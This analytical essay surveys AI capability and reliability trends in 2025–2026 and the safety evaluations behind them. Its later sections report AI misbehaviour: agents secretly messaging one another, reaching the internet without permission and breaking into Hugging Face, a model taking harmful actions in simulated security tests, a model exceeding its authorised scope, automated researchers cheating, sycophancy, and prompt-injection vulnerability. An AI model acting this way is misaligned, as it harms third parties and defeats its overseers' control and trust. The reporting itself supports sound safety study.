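| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
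| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first four rows come from METR (2026). The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and those for Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its method, and the correction lowered recent values by up to a fifth, so the figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably somewhat too high.

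*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November with a new set of tasks, some of which would take people far longer than the old ones. GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report by The Information.

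### How fast the horizon doubles

Anyone who wants to extend this trend first has to decide where it starts. METR gives three doubling times, depending on which models it includes. The last column of this table is a rough calculation of where each trend would have put the best model in September 2026, starting from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon by September 2026 |
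|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 15 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 24 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 48 hours |

Astra came out that month. If a work week is 40 hours, its result was closest to the fastest trend, though METR measured it on a different set of tasks. An early 2026 LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, had predicted that the pace would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning would by then take up a sizeable share of spending on computing power and developers could no longer scale it up as quickly. Faisal relays a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is a little longer than 89 days, but the new tasks could easily account for the difference.

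A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models themselves had not changed. The revision alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

Long tasks are also scarce, with only five of the 228 tasks in the January set taking a person 16 hours or more. METR timed people on five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours and used estimates for the rest. A model that solves nearly all of them could have a horizon of 20 hours or 60, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." By its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR considered the set nearly saturated.

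The doubling time is more trustworthy than any one horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. A plausible systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Astra's horizon anywhere between about 17 and 92 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same amount doesn't change their growth rate. It remains untested whether METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks. If it did, those tasks look shorter than they are, and the true growth rate could be different.

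The steps on METR's scale may not be equal either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models covered most of that easier range during 2024, so part of the apparent acceleration since then may be an artefact of the scale. This can't be the whole explanation, because progress stayed fast afterwards, with the horizon doubling about every 105 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour and Astra's work week.

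### How long hard tests last

AI models now master tests designed to be too hard for them within months. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

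These scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43 problems, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The change hardly affects the conclusion, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to score on, a result of 5% overall would mean only about 9% on the rest.

ARC-AGI-3 measures whether an AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the foundation reported a best AI score of 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in early September, less than six months after the release.

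Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same test on the same day. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information to a model and helps it manage its memory. The lower score used the foundation's standard harness, so it is the fair one to compare with other models' scores. The higher score used context-management features designed by OpenAI. A limitation can therefore come partly from the software around a model, and a better harness may remove it without a new model. That should encourage a hospital whose scribe makes mistakes, although its vendor would still have to build the better harness.

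### From a trend to a particular job

A hospital that wants to know when its AI scribe will stop mixing up the names of two drugs can't get a date from METR's chart, even if the trend continues exactly, because the chart shows an average over software tasks. GPT-5 always failed at a third of the two-hour tasks, and if the hospital's problem resembles those, the average doesn't indicate when it will be fixed.

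Progress on one skill has long been a poor guide to progress on others. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that someone looking at speech recognition scores in 2013 might have predicted the 2015 scores, but could not have known that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. By 2018, language models beat people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

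METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined areas beyond software development, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, though with weaker data. Time horizons in these areas also grew exponentially, but from very different levels, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If AI's time horizon is 1,000 times longer in one job than in another, and both horizons double every four months, the second job lags by about ten doublings, or more than three years.

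METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes ordinary work difficult. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* notes, from METR's own list of differences, that a program must be able to score every task, no task involves dealing with other people or AI agents, and very few punish a single mistake. A medical scribe, by contrast, has to follow a conversation between two people, and a single wrong drug can injure a patient. Witkin concludes that METR's results reveal almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That seems too strong, since a system that couldn't do METR's tasks would surely fail at harder, less structured work, but he is right that success on them isn't enough to show that AI can replace these workers.

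Much of the unevenness may come from how easy the work is to check. Developers can easily reward a model for correct answers when a program can check a calculation or run code. This is harder when people disagree about what a good answer is or won't know for years. In November, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The same post describes AI writing as remarkably bad.

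METR found a similar split in its November update. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

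By this reasoning, an AI scribe's worst errors should be among the easier ones to remove. A developer can play a recording to the scribe and check automatically whether it wrote down the right drug. Omissions of a remark that would have changed the diagnosis may last longer, because identifying them takes judgement.

Some weaknesses also come back. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants, a fault that had seemed fixed. Sam Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had more work to do to make the new models pleasant to use.

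### Progress on real research

OpenAI and Google have published results for tasks that their employees gave to AI, so test scores can be compared with performance on real work. In September, Ramez Naam, a technology writer, interpreted OpenAI's results up to July as showing no improvement. OpenAI released more data in November, using a revised method. Its agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

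That no longer looks flat. With METR's curve and b set at 1, these figures imply that the agents' 50% horizon rose from a little under an hour in March to roughly two and a half or three hours in October, doubling about every four or five months. Performance on real research would then be improving almost as fast as the test results, but from a much lower level. Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is a work week, about 12 to 16 times longer than the agents' October horizon on real research. At these rates, performance on real work is well over a year behind performance on the tests.

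This estimate is very rough. OpenAI warns that employees may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. An hour of work also means different things in the two sets of figures, because METR times people who are new to a task, while an employee who knows the project might do the same work several times faster.

Naam still thinks progress on real work is much slower than forecast. In November he estimated, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's results give task lengths 33 to 41 times higher. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict. Both views could be right if the agents have become much better at long tasks but still fail at a persistent share of short ones.

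OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. The company's researchers said people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though one researcher who works on the early stage of training credited an agent with important suggestions.

AI has also made slow progress on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. METR estimates that people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement, so $10,000 of human work would be expected to yield about 4%. Volunteers had already made training 33 times faster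 than at the start of the contest, which left few easy gains, and newer models may well do better.

### Forecasts that were too slow and too fast

In recent years people have often underestimated how quickly AI would master tests. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) concluded from recent test results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. At the start of 2026, a researcher at METR guessed that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains that this guess felt much too conservative about a month later, when Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. By September, Astra was near the top of the range.

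A forecast of models' time horizon when they don't write out their reasoning was overtaken even faster. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that this horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Astra had therefore passed seven minutes, and perhaps 30, within about five months.

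Predictions that a job would end or a product would arrive have more often been too early. Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists failed partly because their job involves much more than reading scans. Driverless cars also missed the 2020 date in RAND's early scenario. Demonstrations made the remaining work look smaller than it was, because a car can handle ordinary traffic years before it can handle the rare situations that cause crashes.

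In May 2025 people on social media made another forecast of this kind, that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest mental tasks that take a person over an hour. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the industry, argued in *The latest AI scaling graph* that this was absurd for a technology that had trouble with the letters in "strawberry". He was right that 12 months was too soon. The following March, OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 23% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks. But their success rate had doubled by October, so it would have been a bad mistake to take his scepticism as a reason to ignore such tasks for a decade.

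*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress, has erred in both directions. When GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compared it with the scenario. The best model scored 75% on SWE-bench, which tests fixing software bugs, whereas the scenario predicted 85% by the end of that month. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the test was no longer useful, partly because many of its problems rejected correct solutions. The scenario also predicted that AI would succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks by the end of 2025, but GPT-5 reached that success rate only on 25-minute tasks. One commenter couldn't see how any model would close an eightfold gap that year. Naam reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only a few months later than forecast. However, he finds that the original scenario overestimated the length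 of tasks AI could do in real work inside AI companies by a factor of more than 100.

The *AI 2027* scenario may have been too cautious about AI speeding up its own development. METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving nearly twice as fast since October 2025, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* calls this several months ahead of the scenario and notes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario, had moved his forecast later but now expects the "intelligence explosion" in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

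The evidence for such a large revision is weaker than the reaction suggests. METR says its figure, which covers tasks that are easy to check, may exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times and isn't confident in that conclusion. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most useful, because Anthropic removed it.

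Anyone planning around a date should allow for progress coming earlier or later than expected. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks people should prepare for superintelligence in 2027, but warns against plans that fail if it takes longer. A hospital could apply the same advice to its AI scribe by choosing an arrangement it can live with if the next version comes late and can leave if a much better one comes early.

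### What became of earlier limitations

A list of only the weaknesses that AI has overcome makes the next one look temporary too, so the following table also includes weaknesses that remain. Critics regarded some of these limitations as fundamental, while others looked large at the time.

| What AI could not do | When | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Make much use of what it read, despite beating people on a comprehension test | 2018 | Largely overcome; models can process a whole book |
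| Look at a photo or search the web, in the case of Claude, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recalls | Late 2023 | Overcome |
| Complete software tasks longer than a few minutes | 2023 | Overcome for tidy tasks of up to about a work week; the limit is much lower in real research |
| Solve most research-level mathematics problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | Overcome; AI has solved every problem in the corrected set |
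| Do most messy tasks that take over an hour, according to Marcus | May 2025 | Shrinking; OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours |
| Work out unfamiliar environments in ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Mostly overcome; 62.7% on the standard harness |
| Understand what the user wants | Thought to be mostly solved before November 2026 | Back in GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi |
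| Design useful new tests of AI | November 2026 | Remains, though METR's ratings have improved in the past year |
| Write well | November 2026 | Remains, according to Zvi |

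## Whether reliability and safety improve with capability

A more capable AI system may not be more dependable or less dangerous, though people who argue for early action often assume it will be. For example, a hospital's next AI scribe may be able to write an excellent note but not do so consistently.

### An even chance is not enough

METR's best-known time horizons are for a 50% success rate, and horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but 27 minutes at 80%.

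Those two figures determine the shape of METR's curve, so a rough calculation can extend it to higher success rates. The last column of this table shows how long later models would take to reach each rate on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, if the curve kept its shape and horizons doubled every four months:

| Success rate | Longest task for Opus 4.5 | Wait until a model does 4 hours 49 minutes at this rate |
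|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | None |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 14 months |
| 90% | 7 minutes | 22 months |
| 95% | 2 minutes | 2 years 5 months |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 3 years 9 months |

The seven-second figure should not be taken literally, because a few badly designed tasks can make a model look unreliable on short work, and METR's task set is too small to measure a 99% success rate well. The table still suggests that dependable performance does arrive, after a delay. The delay may be shorter than the table implies, since Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours at 80% only a few months after Opus 4.5 appeared, though part of that jump may be due to METR's change of tasks in January.

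### What counts as reliable

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, have helped to measure reliability directly. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow their approach from aviation and nuclear power, where engineers don't settle for good average performance. They use twelve measures, which fall into four groups:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
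- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, data arrives in a different format or the user rephrases the request.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence is a good guide to its success.
- Safety is how often it breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is.

For example, the consistency of an agent's results on a task is

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does one that fails five times. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

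The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 general office and research tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks, five times each. The researchers also rephrased the instructions and deliberately made some of the agents' tools fail.

Accuracy rose steadily over two years, but reliability rose only a little. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% across the 15 agents, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. On the general tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Agents handled broken tools well but often did worse when the wording changed. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to do the same task.

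The rise is slow partly because of how the researchers define consistency. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for consistent results, close to the most accurate agent's 0.85, because it failed so regularly. If a new model succeeds four times out of five at a task its predecessor always failed, consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.36, even though most users would welcome the change. Regular failure has some value, since a hospital can learn which jobs not to hand over. But for someone who mainly wants the work done, the small rise in the score doesn't show that AI agents have hardly become more useful.

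Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they could be wrong about the pace. In *New Paper*, a summary of their work, they note that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They don't believe it, because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. METR's curve follows much the same pattern. In the calculation above, each of those steps takes almost two years, so 99.9% success would come between five and six years after 50% success. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think AI needs at least 99.9% accuracy before anyone can ignore its unreliability in unsupervised, high-stakes work.

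### Doing the same job three times

A newer test shows how much the best models' success at everyday work depends on luck. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) describes 100 tasks, such as reconciling receipts with a spreadsheet, in workspaces full of outdated records and suspicious messages. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 62.5% of its attempts. Given three tries at each task, it passed 75.1% of tasks at least once and 48.8% all three times.

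Astra therefore passed about half the tasks every time, failed a quarter every time, and had mixed results on the remaining quarter. If its failures had been spread randomly across the tasks, it would have passed only 24% of them three times in a row. This pattern is fairly good for a buyer, because testing can identify the tasks Astra consistently fails. The main risk is in the mixed quarter, where one successful demonstration is weak evidence that Astra will succeed again.

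The grading was strict. In one task, agents picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but 331 attempts failed only because the answer didn't name the files that supported the choice. Some of the variation between attempts may also come from the AI judge, which graded each attempt once. Koc works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses in the test.

Average success on everyday tasks is improving. On OpenAI's own test, the score rose from 49.3% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, to 80% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. But an average score doesn't measure consistency, such as whether Astra would plan the same week's meals correctly if asked twice.

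Stronger models seem to be more dependable on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on questions such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. When models had to be right across repeated attempts and closely related questions, the top five averaged 85.8% and the lowest-scoring model got 18.6%.

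Arithmetic may explain much of the top models' drop, since four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right will all be right only 89% of the time. A small error rate adds up in the same way when a hospital uses an AI scribe for thousands of appointments.

### Confident false statements

An AI scribe's errors do less harm if it marks the lines it may have wrong, because a doctor who reads "drug name unclear" can ask the patient. But language models have confidently stated falsehoods since the first chatbots, and many of Ontario's approved AI scribes did too. One probable reason is that many tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model trained to do well on them learns to guess.

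Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent after every task how confident it was that it had succeeded. They then measured calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures.

Calibration has clearly improved. Claude models did best, and Opus 4.7 was underconfident on the general tasks. On the airline tasks, though, every agent was badly overconfident, and the newer Claude models improved only modestly.

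Discrimination, or how well an agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, has improved on the airline tasks but not on the general ones, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The highest score in Princeton's table is 0.75, but the most accurate agent scores only 0.54. Such an agent may correctly estimate that it gets about 20% of its answers wrong, while its confidence in each answer does little to show which ones.

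This makes confident errors hard to eliminate. A developer could train a scribe to leave a gap whenever its confidence was low, but with discrimination of 0.54, it would omit many correct details and keep many false ones, so doctors would still have to read the whole note. Rising discrimination from one model to the next is therefore a better measure of progress than a fall in total errors.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

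An AI agent that handles email reads messages from strangers, some of which may contain instructions meant for the agent. Researchers call this prompt injection. Ordinary software can usually keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives both as text and has to decide which parts to follow. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes, but it can still make them, and an attacker can keep rewording the message.

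The problem seems widespread, though recent figures measure it only roughly. Marcus, in *Autonomous Agents are a Shitshow*, relays a study by researchers from several universities, NVIDIA and Elloe AI Labs, who examined 847 agents in use in health care, finance and other fields. They found that 91% were vulnerable to attacks that combine several harmless-looking steps into a harmful one. Among agents that keep a memory, 94% were vulnerable to someone planting false information in it. These figures measure how many agents an attacker could fool, not how often an attack works, so we can't tell from them whether newer models resist better.

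ShellBench's safety score covers carelessness as well as falling for traps such as phishing messages and planted instructions. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of all attempts. In one task, they recommended paying a bill twice or paying the wrong amount in 40.3% of cases. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reports that 2,589 of the 26,151 attempts that were otherwise correct, or about 10%, failed on safety.

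An organisation can limit the damage from attacks without waiting for a better model. If an agent can't make payments, nobody can trick it into making one. This protection tends to weaken as models improve, because people give more capable agents access to more accounts and files. Suppose a new model falls for hidden instructions half as often, but its owner lets it handle ten times as much money. The expected loss would be five times as high.

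### Newer models on safety tests

On ordinary tasks, more capable agents break fewer rules. In the Princeton study's table, the least accurate agent followed its rules on 67% of tasks and the most accurate on 99%. Wrong charges and refunds remain the most common breach in the airline tests. Among leading models, GPT-5.5 committed violations of medium or high severity on 6% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12%, according to *AI's Reliability Gap*, Arachne Mag's commentary on the study.

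After some of its models broke into outside systems during faulty security tests, Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also tested for what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on with its task. This had generally declined from one released model to the next.

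The improvement doesn't seem to come from capability alone. An internal Anthropic model roughly as capable as Mythos 5 stopped its attack once it identified the target as real, whereas Mythos 5 continued despite strong evidence that the target was real. The internal model's stopping may have been chance, since it usually continued when researchers reran it from earlier points. Anthropic couldn't find a single cause of the biased reasoning, but adding more safety exercises to a model's training reduced it. Rabanser and colleagues similarly suspect that calibration and rule-following improved because developers worked on them while giving consistency less attention. If so, a buyer should ask what a vendor is training its next model to do better, since the buyer can't learn that from a forecast of higher capability.

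Other evidence suggests that safety does not always improve with capability. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. If developers make AI more capable by having many agents work together, they may lose some of the safety they built into each one.

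Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" between two of its models. Such a rating can rise even while behaviour improves, because risk depends on how much damage a model could do as well as how often it misbehaves. The rating may therefore be more informative than a behaviour score, in which a harmful act counts the same whether the model is weak or strong.

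All these results depend on tests that can miss the worst behaviour. Anthropic's checks before release did not show how badly Mythos 5 might behave. The company had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and contained mixed signals about whether it was real. One of its newer monitors would also have missed the incident, because it concluded from Mythos 5's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

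The 30% figure is hard to interpret too, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better in a real system, but Mythos 5 had also said it was in a simulation when it wasn't.

### AI that repairs AI

More capable AI could also improve safety by doing safety research. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception, breaches of privacy and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Working on one kind at a time, Claude searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model, tested the result and tried again.

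Anthropic measured success by how much of the gap to a perfect score Claude closed. If a model scored 60 out of 100 and Claude's method raised it to 90, it would have closed 75% of the gap. The results ranged from 26% to 96% across the ten failures. The methods also worked on safety tests Claude hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, without making the models worse on the other abilities Anthropic checked.

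On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the methods of six experienced safety researchers. The researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't test and revise their ideas, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in a single run. That makes the comparison uneven, though being able to make so many attempts is a real advantage.

Anthropic then gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its safety training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, almost as much as the 72% for the released version. This result supports Paul Christiano's hope that weaker systems can help make their successors safe. It is also relevant to Li Gan's model of a slowdown, in which the outcome depends on how productive safety research is.

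The main limitation is that Claude could only repair faults that someone already knew how to measure. It could not have been assigned to fix the fault that the exercise exposed in Mythos 5, because no test for it existed. Anthropic also didn't check whether the repairs last when a model is later trained extensively on other tasks, which is how developers add many new abilities.

Anthropic used another Claude model to monitor the automated researchers, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of their work, or 2.4%. Anthropic warns that future models may hide their cheating better.

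### Dangerous before it is dependable

John Burn-Murdoch and Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times argued in July that AI can become dangerous long before it becomes reliable. Burn-Murdoch observed that an AI that succeeds at hacking tasks half the time could already do large-scale harm, whereas one that replaces workers has to succeed almost every time, across much messier work. O'Connor concluded that people may have built a technology capable enough to be dangerous but still too unreliable to be useful in many fields. India's chief economic adviser summarised their column in Mint.

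A criminal using AI may need only one attempt to succeed. If the AI breaks into a given system half the time and the criminal tries ten systems, the chance that every attempt fails is less than one in a thousand. But a hospital has to deal with every error its AI scribe makes. If the scribe gets 99% of notes right and doctors see 300 patients a day, about three patients a day will have a faulty record.

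Unreliability holds attackers back when an attack has many stages. If an AI has an 80% chance of completing each of ten steps, it completes all ten only 11% of the time. But an attacker who can make 20 attempts has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The International AI Safety Report concluded in early 2026 that AI could not reliably carry out long attacks without human help, as TechInformed reported. But the break-in at Hugging Face in July showed that AI agents could get much further without human direction than that conclusion might suggest.

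Dangerous and useful applications differ less than they first seem to, because some useful work also tolerates failure. If a computer can check a mathematical proof, a model that fails nine times out of ten is still valuable. Companies can also use an unreliable AI to search their own software for flaws, though they have to find nearly all of them while an attacker needs only one. A failed attack can also hurt the attacker's chances by alerting the victim. How much reliability matters depends on how serious each failure is and who bears the consequences. The scribe is a hard case because a doctor has to spend time checking every note, and the patient suffers if the doctor misses an error.

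O'Connor asked whether AI companies should now have an incentive to work on reliability instead of ever greater capability. India's adviser replied that making AI succeed at useful tasks does not prevent it from succeeding at dangerous ones. The adviser is right, and greater reliability could even increase the danger, since an agent that no longer loses track halfway through a long job would also be better at break-ins. Greater reliability reduces the risk from AI's mistakes, but companies need separate safeguards against its dangerous capabilities.

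Those safeguards also have to be ready much sooner. On the rough timetable at the start of this section, models take almost four years to go from succeeding at a long task half the time to succeeding 99% of the time. A hospital can spend those years running pilots and keeping doctors in charge of every note, but a developer has to control the dangerous uses from the start of that period.

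## Whether early use reveals risks in time

Iterative deployment works as a safety policy only if use exposes faults while people can still act on them. Events in 2025 and 2026 allow a rough test. In the best case, OpenAI noticed a mistake within three days and reversed it within five. In other cases, OpenAI took weeks to find out what its own agents had done. Use may also weaken users' skills, which nobody thinks to check.

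### Five days in April

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff could see by Sunday that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night, started restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

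OpenAI attributes the fault partly to a new training signal that rewarded the model for the kinds of answers users marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Several other changes had also looked good separately, but the company believes that all the changes together weakened an existing signal that had kept flattery in check.

This is the strongest evidence for learning by doing among the recent cases, but OpenAI could have learned much of what it did without releasing the model. Some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for a while, but the checks before launch did not test for it. OpenAI could have run such a test without exposing users to the fault. After the release, it promised to add one and to let problems of this kind block a launch.

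The update had also passed a small trial with real users, who liked it. This is a problem for the advice to begin with a pilot, which Gans, Tewari and Clifford all give in some form. OpenAI judged the trial by measures such as thumbs-up ratings and usage, which favour a flattering model. It would probably have reached the same wrong conclusion from a trial ten times as large. A pilot can reveal only the harms its organisers measure, so an AI scribe that records the wrong drugs could pass one that measures only whether doctors like using it.

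OpenAI probably did need wide use to learn one lesson, that many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It had seen less of this a year earlier. Laboratory tests of a model would not have shown the change, because it was in what users asked for.

The model's flattery was also unusually easy to notice because it appeared suddenly, and users could compare the model with the previous week's version. If the flattery had increased gradually over a year of small updates, OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the update as endorsing harmful ideas, and restoring the old version could not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

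### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents mainly responsible ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Customers never had access to that model, so they couldn't have discovered the problem.

OpenAI's staff did have the model, and they had several chances to discover the problem. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the alert on 27 June.

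| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents, though OpenAI meant them to work separately |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages, and some agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | The security team opens an incident after an outage, then rebuilds the affected system |
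| 8 July | The agents are exchanging messages and reaching the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the break-in to its own agents |

OpenAI understood what had happened about eight weeks after the first sighting by staff, and it found out partly by accident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that the company asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

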